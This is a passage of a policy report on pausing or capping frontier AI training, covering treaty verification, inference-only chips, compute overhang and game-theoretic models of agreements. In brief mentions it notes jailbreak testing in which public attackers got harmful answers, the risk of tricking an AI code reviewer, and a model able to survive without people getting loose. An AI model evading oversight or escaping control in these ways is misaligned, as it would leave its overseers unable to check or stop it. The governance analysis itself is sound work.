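| Chip registers | Where new chips go, and who owns most existing ones | Feasible now for new chips, incomplete for those already sold |
| Site inspection | What equipment is at a known site, and whether it is switched off | Long used in arms control |
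| Workload monitoring | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Usable with inspectors present; secure remote methods are years away |
| Checks on research | Whether known laboratories keep to the rules, and sometimes whether a secret project exists | Interviews and whistleblowing are ready; most automated checks are not |

**Chip registers.** Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register, which it would update at least every 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that tracking new chips would work today, because the chips come from very few suppliers and governments could halt production in any factory that refused to take part. Chips already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them, but inspectors would also need to know where the chips are,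 and its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total.

**Site inspection.** The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, and the United States has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since 1978. Similar monitoring of AI sites could confirm that chips were present or had no power, but it would reveal less about what a working chip was doing.

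The treaty's rules for surprise inspections are weak because every member of the Executive Council must agree to an inspection. The Council begins with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no such veto, although no member has ever demanded a surprise inspection under it. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, but a suspicion that neither can check on site could harm the agreement as much as a proven violation.

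**Workload monitoring.** Network traffic and power use help inspectors tell whether chips are training a model or running one, because chips exchange far more data during training. Slower connections between chips, or chips built only for inference, could also help restrict hardware to running models. Inspectors can rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the declared result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could withstand tampering by a capable state, and they hope that fitting it to existing chips would take another year or two. Until then, chips that inspectors could not verify would have to stay off.

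Distinguishing training from inference would not be enough if the treaty also had to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research. Inspectors would then need to know what the model was working on, which a power meter cannot show.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking on research. The ones closest to use are whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work and signed statements from several employees. The American financial regulator's whistleblower programme, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families.

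At known laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need proof that the review took place and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Reviewing the code for each approved training run is more promising, because someone who had secretly discovered a better algorithm would want a large cluster to make full use of it, and would have to reveal the algorithm to get one.

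The weakest part of the system is finding small undeclared sites, because they look much like other commercial premises. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the cap was lowered, detection would be the first part to fail, and that it would fail at sites still far larger than the treaty's 16-chip limit. According to their comparison, neither the Compute Pause Button nor *Keep the Future Human* includes any method for finding hidden sites.

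Scher also regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse if AI learns to do research without human experts, because a secret project would then employ fewer people who might report it. Verification could still make a very large secret run difficult. Whether smaller runs matter depends on how efficient algorithms have become, so the restrictions on research and the search for hidden chips depend on each other.

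### How the limit would end

Finke examined eight international treaty regimes, mostly on weapons and the environment. None includes conditions for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They contain dates, extensions and rights of withdrawal instead, so a safety-based exit would be new. The table gives Finke's judgement of seven options.

| Exit | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
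|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Sufficient progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | – | – | High | Medium |

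An expiry date is the simplest way to end the cap, but companies that expected the cap to lapse would spend its last months preparing enormous runs. Everyone with an interest in the outcome would also know when to lobby.

A safety finding tracks the danger more closely, provided somebody can define what counts as one. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the overall risk, but they might reject the answer if, for example, they cared more about unemployment than about loss of control. They could instead specify technical achievements, such as a mathematical proof that a system cannot cause certain harms, though many developers treat such a proof as unachievable.

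Another is resistance to people who try to make a model produce dangerous material. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty's members had accepted the first result as proof of safety, they would have lifted the limit too early.

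A record without serious incidents is an easily understood condition for lifting the limit, but it gives officials little information about larger models. Someone who wanted the limit to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open, but suggest several years of demonstrated success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global supervision. The United States and China would in effect make the decision, because every council member must agree to changes to the treaty. All the parties would review the treaty every three years, but they could only recommend amendments.

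Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose safety conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention, which committed states to research on the ozone layer two years before they agreed on binding limits, but the cap would apply from the start. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

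The most important difference between the two plans is what happens when governments disagree. Under Finke's plan, the cap expires unless they agree on conditions or an extension, however dangerous AI still is. Under the model treaty, the cap continues unless both great powers want to relax it, even if the danger has passed. A negotiator who fears extinction will prefer the treaty's default, and one who fears a permanent ban will prefer Finke's. The choice depends on which mistake seems worse, so more research on verification would not settle it.

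Raising the cap in stages, which resembles Carlsmith's series of gates, makes either mistake smaller. Finke expects the cap to rise gradually, with a condition for each increase. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP could take three tenfold steps. The parties would need to agree only on the next increase, not on what would make superintelligence safe. They could reverse a step only if developers had kept the new models' weights secure, since lowering the cap cannot remove a model that thousands of people have already copied.

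### Could the limit become permanent or concentrate power?

The history of arms treaties gives some support to Matthew Barnett's fear that nobody would end a pause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Limits on the great powers' own weapons have been less durable. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, although the treaty had no end date. Japan withdrew from the Washington Naval Treaty, and New START, the last of the American-Russian agreements in Finke's survey, has expired.

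This record suggests that the United States or China would probably leave an AI treaty it no longer wanted. Weaker countries have more reason to worry, because an AI limit could end up as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the others to acquire them. If the council members set up a joint project and raised the cap for it alone, the moratorium would end for them but remain in place permanently for everyone else. Finke assumes that developers outside such a project would remain under the original restrictions.

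The model treaty would give its two leading members a great deal of power. They could amend it without the consent of the others, and might eventually be able to switch off chips remotely. Their inspectors would approve training runs in other countries and interview researchers there. Members could respond to a suspected violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes, even against countries that had never signed. They would have to explain each attack publicly and end it once the threat had gone, but the same small council would judge whether the attack was justified.

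Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. This is a serious answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a weaker one for someone who thinks it is decades away, since the monitoring would begin immediately while the dictatorship it is meant to prevent would remain hypothetical.

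Scher acknowledges that governments could use some of the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Protected channels for whistleblowers carry little of this risk, but monitoring researchers' computers and tracking their employment carry much more. A treaty could give the more intrusive powers an expiry date separate from the cap's, so that governments would have to vote to keep them. It could also add council members without a frontier AI industry, though each addition would make it harder to reach the unanimous decision required to lift the cap.

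## Stopping training by changing which chips are made

A cap on training runs is hard to check because the same chips can train a model one week and run one for customers the next. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones.

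Barry Eichengreen, Will Fithian and Wesley Holliday, three of the group, summarised the plan in an opinion piece that Mint ran in English and the Mexican newspaper *Vanguardia* ran as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*. Fithian, a statistician, and Holliday, a philosopher, gave more detail in an interview with the science magazine Nautilus. The plan goes like this:

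1. The United States and China agree to pause, each on condition that it can verify the other's compliance.
2. Factories stop producing training-capable chips, such as the Nvidia chips in today's large data centres.
3. Governments find and register the vast majority of existing chips, and check that nobody is training frontier models on them.
4. Factories produce inference-only chips, and owners retire the older stock as the new chips become plentiful.
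5. The pause lasts about ten years, or longer if training methods improve slowly enough.

The plan is meant to make frontier-scale training impractical. Somebody with a single computer could still train a small model, probably without anyone noticing.

### What training needs that inference doesn't

To answer a question, a model passes the text through its layers, multiplying by the weights at each layer without changing them. In training, the system must also keep the intermediate results and work backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It combines these figures, called gradients, across all the chips. An optimiser then uses them, along with running averages of earlier gradients, to adjust every weight, and the cycle repeats.

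The hardware used for *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centric language models, shows what training requires. The models were trained on up to 64 linked systems from the chip maker Cerebras. A separate memory unit stored all the weights, gradients and optimiser states, and a special network combined the gradients and sent them back to that unit at the end of each cycle. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, before counting intermediate results, while inference needs two bytes or fewer.

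Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training requires. Restricting those operations is hard because the backward calculation in training consists mostly of the same kind of multiplication as the forward one. Designers can instead restrict memory, the connections between chips or the order in which a chip performs its operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and Sohu as existing designs that favour inference, but warns that people could probably repurpose some of them for training fairly easily. A blog post had already described doing this with Inferentia.

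A stricter design builds the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits, so they cannot be updated. A company called Taalas already makes chips that each run a single model. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), these chips produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU, the general-purpose AI chip that Nvidia sells. Fixing the weights in silicon also makes them harder to copy, which gives developers a commercial reason to like the design. Few companies want such chips now because a better model soon replaces the one they run. Eichengreen and colleagues point out that a pause would remove that problem.

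The drawback is that nobody can retrain the model on the chip either. If researchers later discover that an approved model helps people make weapons when they phrase a request a certain way, its developer can filter requests or replace the chips, but it can't correct the weights. Regulators would therefore have to be more confident in a model before approving it than if they could demand a software update.

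Holliday also mentions chips that accept only approved models. These could run several models, including corrected versions, but they need a reliable way to identify the model. Scher expects this to be difficult because AI hardware and software are proprietary. Restricting chips to approved models also matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a problem. If an inference-only chip accepted any weights, a developer could generate the attempts on thousands of such chips and update the model on a much smaller number of old chips. The plan would therefore prevent recursive self-improvement through training, as Holliday claims, only if the new chips accepted only approved models or had fixed weights.

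### The promise of continued use

The plan answers a common objection to a pause, that society would lose the benefits of AI. Eichengreen and his co-authors say that countries could keep the economic benefits of inference while avoiding disruption from further training. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for its plan, a pause agreed between the United States and China. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, adding that people need to avoid the risks of AI to enjoy the growth.

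This has some support outside the movement for a pause. When technology shares fell after Amodei's September essay, analysts said companies could keep serving customers with current models during a pause. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected no "material slowdown" in growth, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). But he was discussing a pause in developing new models, not ten years without new training chips.

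The promise becomes weaker over a decade, because the knowledge in a model with fixed weights gets older every year, even if the model can look up recent events. The plan also gives up whatever better models would have brought, including the cures that Amodei fears a pause would delay. It is mainly a rebuttal to his claim that a pause is infeasible, and only partly to his claim that one is undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a reason to accept these losses. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, and thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

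Continued use of existing models also has dangers. Inference-only chips would make it cheaper to let a finished model reason for longer, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes as the route to higher capability. They would also let people run more agents at once. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of copies of models that already existed. A hardwired pause would prevent the training of better successors to those models, but it could make running more copies of them affordable.

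### Where governments could apply pressure

The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so delivering one secretly would be difficult. ASML depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz come from only a few places. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

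*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses the same concentration of suppliers to argue for stopping new AI chips altogether. The hardwired pause is more complicated because chip production has to continue. An ASML machine can print a training chip, an inference chip or a phone processor, so a ban on new machines would restrict all three, and factories could still make forbidden chips on the machines they have. Inspectors would therefore need to see what each factory was printing. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept in Mint that governments would have to monitor chip fabrication strictly.

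High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging may be better targets for restrictions than lithography. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took about 90% of the world's supply of each, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). A limit on high-bandwidth memory would therefore hardly affect phones. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the dominant suppliers of this memory. The limit might even favour the strictest inference-only chips, which have the weights built into their circuits and don't have to fetch them from separate memory. Programmable inference chips would still need the memory, and inspectors would have to check where it went.

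Such control can also weaken over time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that it depends on market share, inventories, the cost of switching suppliers and the time needed to build new capacity. A determined government could build a good deal of that capacity in ten years. TechCentral.ie's *The great threat from artificial intelligence* suggests that competitors could eventually surpass ASML.

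### The chips that already exist

Fithian's main reply to worries about cheating is that it would have to be done on an enormous scale. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, in a data centre larger than Central Park. He adds that buying such expensive equipment leaves records. An American business that spends $10 million on computers, for example, reports the purchase to the tax authorities to claim a large deduction.

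Epoch AI counts 20.2 million existing AI chips, so a census that found 99% of them would miss about 200,000, twice the number Fithian gives for Astra. Many AI chips are weaker than Astra's, and a cheat would need to gather the missed ones in one place with enough power, but they could still be enough for a frontier run. Tax records help find chips that companies own, but they are of little use when a government is hiding the chips.

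Until the old chips are gone, inspectors also have to check how owners use the registered ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter outside the chips could detect the regular rhythm of training hidden in an inference workload, usually within a day. If the two governments don't trust such tools, they may have to disconnect the chips. *The Closing Window* points out that this would end the economic benefits of running existing models. The plan's main appeal therefore depends on verification during the first few years.

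The length of this period depends on how soon new chips arrive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the closest independent assessment, put inference-only chips one to four years away and rated their feasibility as medium. If the old production lines closed immediately, companies could use their research chips to serve customers instead. In Gan's baseline, where research takes half of a company's computing power and customers 45%, this would roughly double the computing power available to customers. But if customer demand grew 2.6-fold a year, as computing capacity has, it would use up the increase in about nine months.

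The alternative is to keep making training-capable chips until their replacements are ready. If capacity continued to grow 2.6-fold a year, after two years there would be nearly seven times as much training-capable computing power to register and retire.

Once the new chips are in production, the hardwired pause has an advantage over a pause that only forbids certain uses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that if computing power keeps growing while both sides comply, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Under the hardwired pause, the growth would be in chips that can't train. The compute overhang at the end of the pause would also be smaller, because developers would have to wait for new training chips. If one country left early, that wait would give the others some warning.

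### Can it last ten years?

Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that hiding a violation could become easier as training grows more efficient. The table starts from 100,000 chips and shows how many chips would match the Astra run in the same number of months. The first column uses the historical rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite for their treaty, and the other two assume slower progress.

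| Time since the pause began | Efficiency triples every year | Triples every two years | Triples every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3,700 chips | 19,000 | 72,000 |
| 5 years | 410 | 6,400 | 58,000 |
| 10 years | 2 | 410 | 33,000 |

A model well beyond Astra would need more, but even ten times as many would still be a small number. At the historical rate, retiring AI chips would no longer be enough to stop training by the end, because gaming computers could be used instead.

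A hardwired pause would slow efficiency research by making training chips scarce, but it wouldn't stop it. Scher notes that such research needs relatively few chips. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how Chinese laboratories used better software to train leading models on the weaker chips that American export rules still allowed. Those chips were legal because they fell below a performance threshold, so the example is stronger evidence against relying on inference chips that are merely bad at training than against relying on chips with fixed weights. Every intervention Eichengreen and his co-authors list in their article controls hardware or materials, but the pause would probably need limits on research as well to last a decade.

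The plan includes "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. These would let safety research continue, but they could also undermine the plan, because transparent work can teach outsiders to train more efficiently. A preserve with 10,000 chips would need at least 40 to 60 months to repeat the Astra run with current methods, but only four to six months once training was ten times as efficient, so its governors would have to remove chips as methods improved.

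### Who would lose money

Share prices are an early indication of how chip makers would fare. On September 14, the Monday after Amodei's essay, Nvidia fell 3%, AMD 4% and Intel 6%, although Amodei had not proposed banning any of their products. Manufacturers and memory makers could replace part of their lost training-chip orders with orders for inference chips. Nvidia has more to lose. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the GPU's dominance in training to its software and flexibility, and a chip that runs one model needs little of either.

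AI companies have also committed to buying computing power years ahead. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Governments would have to decide who pays if the law forbids the chips needed to fulfil those contracts.

Other companies would profit from the pause and so would have a reason to argue that it was too early to resume training. A manufacturer with a factory full of chips for one model would lose heavily if a better model appeared. The developers of the approved models could become "privileged monopolists", as the three authors concede, unless regulation kept them from exploiting their position.

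### Countries outside the agreement

The full ten years depend on both China and the United States wanting to pause. Fithian told Nautilus that China has come closest to building the whole supply chain at home but still needs foreign components, and that it has less AI hardware in total than OpenAI. That would make it hard for China to overtake American companies quickly, but this is less reassuring if those companies have stopped training.

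*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, February 2026) cites an estimate that new American rules would let Chinese buyers purchase nearly a million of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. Those factories might produce a few hundred thousand. Even if each of Astra's chips did the work of several Chinese ones, China could approach the scale of Astra's run within a year or two. Fithian accepts that outsiders could only slow down a superpower that openly refused to pause. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while, and that this might interest China in joining.

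The three authors take some encouragement from the containment of nuclear weapons. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a Free Beacon newsletter published in August, before their proposal, points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that American protection did more than the treaty to stop allies from building one. This is a fair objection to relying on treaties, but a weaker one to controlling chips, which is itself a use of power and works on countries that haven't signed anything. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposed refusing advanced chips to any state without certified rules for frontier AI, while the United States and its allies trained frontier models in a joint project.

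Under the hardwired pause, the countries that control the supply of training chips would have to give up new ones themselves. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness would be the hardest part of the plan, though he thought that could change within months if AI-enabled attacks began to cripple critical infrastructure.

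## Models of delay, rivalry and agreement

Unless a halt to training also covers chip factories, computing power keeps accumulating, and developers can use all of it at once when the halt ends. This compute overhang was a standard objection in the 2023 debate. Later models address how soon a rival would catch up, when two rivals would keep an agreement, and how long a delay is worth having.

### The jump at the end of a pause

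Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that capabilities would leap if governments suddenly lifted a long pause, because AI chips would have kept improving. These chips' performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years from 2006 to 2021, a rate that gives a 16-fold gain in ten years. Researchers would then have no intermediate models on which to find and correct mistakes. Belrose thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from leaps like this.

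Her figure counts only improvements in chips, but companies also buy more chips. If usable computing power grows fivefold a year and a six-month halt does not restrict chip production, training runs after the halt could be √5, or about 2.2, times larger than before it. After a one-year halt they could be 5 times larger, and after two years 25 times. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the six-month figure would rise to 3.9, measured in effective computing power.

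The first run after the pause is no larger than one the company could have started on that date anyway. The pause prevents the smaller runs that would have come before it. The 2.2 figure also depends on companies continuing to buy chips they can't train on. If budgets stayed flat and only price-performance improved at Belrose's rate, the first run after six months would be about 15% larger.

History is of little help here. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for a similar jump in other technologies and found none. A reader of the AI Impacts blog replied that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend on computing power, which gets cheaper during a pause. Leicht thinks AI faces "little to no" overhang today, because researchers made each breakthrough about as early as the available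 computers allowed. If he is right, a pause would create an overhang where there is little or none now.

The surest way to avoid an overhang is to stop making chips that can train models. Another way is to keep a cap after training resumes and raise it gradually. Belrose objected that the amount of hardware that developers could legally use would still grow faster than without a pause. That is true if the cap has to catch up with the old trend. After a six-month halt, a cap that rose tenfold a year would catch up in about 14 months. But regulators could let the cap rise fivefold a year, the old rate, and it would stay six months behind the trend permanently. Companies would then always own about 2.2 times the computing power they could legally use in a training run, which would constantly tempt them to exceed the cap.

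A slowdown also builds up unused computing capacity if its limits rise more slowly than the supply of chips, but that capacity does harm only if somebody lifts the limits suddenly. Redirecting chips to safety research doesn't remove the capacity either, because they can go back to capability research overnight.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Li Gan's working paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) adds a rival country to his model of a company moving from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output himself.

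The follower starts six months behind and has two sources of progress. One is its own research, which speeds up as its computing power and its models improve. The other is diffusion, or learning from the leader's published methods, leaked ideas and products. Diffusion is faster when there is more to learn, so in the simplest version the follower's speed is

*a* + *δG*,

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In Gan's example *δ* is 10.6%, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

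Now suppose the leader stops. The follower covers the first part of the gap quickly, but it has less to copy as it gets closer, and covers the last part almost entirely by its own research. With *u* = *δG*/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, catching up takes

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months.

The leader can always stop for longer than its raw lead, which is the time by which the follower trails while both are moving. In the example, a six-month lead lets the leader stop for 12 months.

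The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. Gan took it and the length of the lead from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then worked backwards to estimate the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the true lead were four months and catching up still took a year, diffusion would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress. With a lead of eight months, it would have to supply 58%.

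A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, matching that pace takes only about 0.86% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But at 0.86%, the lead shrinks almost to nothing, and the leader would have no time to respond to a surprise.

### When a domestic rule makes things worse

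Gan also tested several of the AI Futures Project's domestic rules against a follower that never slows down. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe in either country. In the first column, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI defensively. In the second, the other country carries on until it finishes too.

| What the leader does | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to completion |
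|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Gives 70% of computing power to customers, 25% to safety and 5% to capabilities | 41% | 86% |
| Makes researchers wait before using each new model | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Pauses for 24 months by agreement with the follower | 7% | 79% |

The waiting rule and the risk ceiling make the leader's development safer if there is no follower. When a second country is following, they do harm because they slow the leader most at the end, when models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, so two countries run very dangerous systems at once. Fixed shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly.

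The ranking of the rules is more useful than the percentages, but it differs between columns. A 12-month pause by the leader beats fixed shares in the first column but not in the second. Which column is closer to reality depends on whether a country with very advanced AI could, and would, make a rival's AI safe.

Gan's model can't settle the argument about overhang, because it treats the danger of a step as depending on how capable the system is and how much safety knowledge people have, with no extra danger from taking steps in quick succession. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and research speeds up with the square root of computing power. After a three-year pause, the leader would cover in 3.6 months what would otherwise have taken 18. A one-year pause would delay the final stage by only about five months. Belrose would call this rapid catch-up the most dangerous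 part of the plan.

### When both countries would keep an agreement

Two countries can pause for longer than one, provided that neither cheats. To study this, *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. The payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling the technology and the cost of development:

| Outcome for one country | Payoff |
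|---|---|
| It advances while the other pauses | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each does better by continuing its AI programme whether or not the other pauses, so without monitoring they race. With monitoring, one country may catch the other cheating in time to restart its own programme, and then both are racing again.

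Suppose inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months in which a response still works. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). Cheating then stops being attractive when

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*.

Monitoring also costs money, so an agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the example, each country pays 27*m* for *m* detections a month and gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27 = 0.056 detections a month. Deterring cheating at that rate requires a response time of at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

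Monitoring can deter cheating without catching most of it. At the start of the pause, when the response time is 12 months, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence catches only 32% of cheats in time, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that fears extinction may still want this stricter standard, but under these payoffs it would make the agreement a net loss.

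Racing also remains a stable outcome, because neither country gains by complying alone if it expects the other to cheat. The condition therefore shows when an agreement could hold, but not whether two suspicious governments would reach one.

### How the example reaches month 18.9

The response time shrinks even if everybody complies. The visible gap stays the same, but chips accumulate, so a secret programme that starts in month 18 has more of them than one that starts in month 0. The table shows the example over the course of the pause. The payoff from cooperation has to be at least 1.0, which is the payoff from racing.

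| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detections needed a month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

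The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and small changes in those values move the date a long way.

| Change to the example | Agreement can hold until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
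| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as chips accumulate | Month 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never possible |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |

The game also uses milder risks than the rest of the paper, with a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race. The agreement depends on the leader's threat to restart the race if the follower cheats. With the model's own figure of 80%, that threat is not believable at first, because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate the cheating, and the follower knows this. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

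The game also assumes that a follower wins if it overtakes the frozen leader. But in the main example, the leader would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best experts, even after waiting out a full 36-month pause. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

Growing research capacity shortens the response time in every variant in the paper, so this mechanism is more robust than the date. If neither country added training chips during the pause and algorithms did not improve, the follower's catch-up time would stay constant at more than 12 months. Gan's result therefore supports including chip production in the agreement or making inspections stricter every year. The AI Futures Project's plan for a five-year pause between the United States and China would need one of these measures.

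### How governments could lose the option

These calculations assume that governments can still stop training when they decide to. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) describes 15 developments that could take away that ability. He sorts them into four groups and judges how hard each would be to undo.

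| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Existing chips spread too widely to track; too many factories make new ones | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips |
| Limits on training | More efficient algorithms; new approaches to AI | Training across many small sites; limits on research fail | – |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one that can survive without people gets loose | – | – |
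| Politics | – | Society comes to depend on AI; war or a more divided world | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

All three developments in the "dangerous models" row are almost irreversible because training is much easier to police than inference. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves copies on many machines, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone.

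Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a directly harmful one, so an AI that automates AI research qualifies even if it can't yet cause direct harm itself. By that definition, the critical date may come before any alarming test result. He adds that there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do.

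He therefore wants governments to act early, but his list of actions doesn't include an early pause. Governments would put location trackers in new chips, steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning it, fund research on monitoring, and make developers report capabilities and incidents. The United States and China would tell each other where their big data centres are. These measures cost much less than a halt, and they would also lower the cost of monitoring, which Gan's agreement depends on.

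The paper gives no probabilities or dates, so it can't show how quickly the window is closing. It also judges restraint by the standard of the institute's own treaty. A government that wanted only liability rules or public risk reports could lose much of the ability Barnett describes and still get what it wanted.

### How long to wait, and for whose sake

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction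 below 97%. If success added just 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Delay changes the calculation because safety research can lower the risk. If *p* is the risk today, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, the best wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

or zero if that comes out negative. The table applies the formula with Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400.

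| Risk if launched today | Research cuts risk by 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
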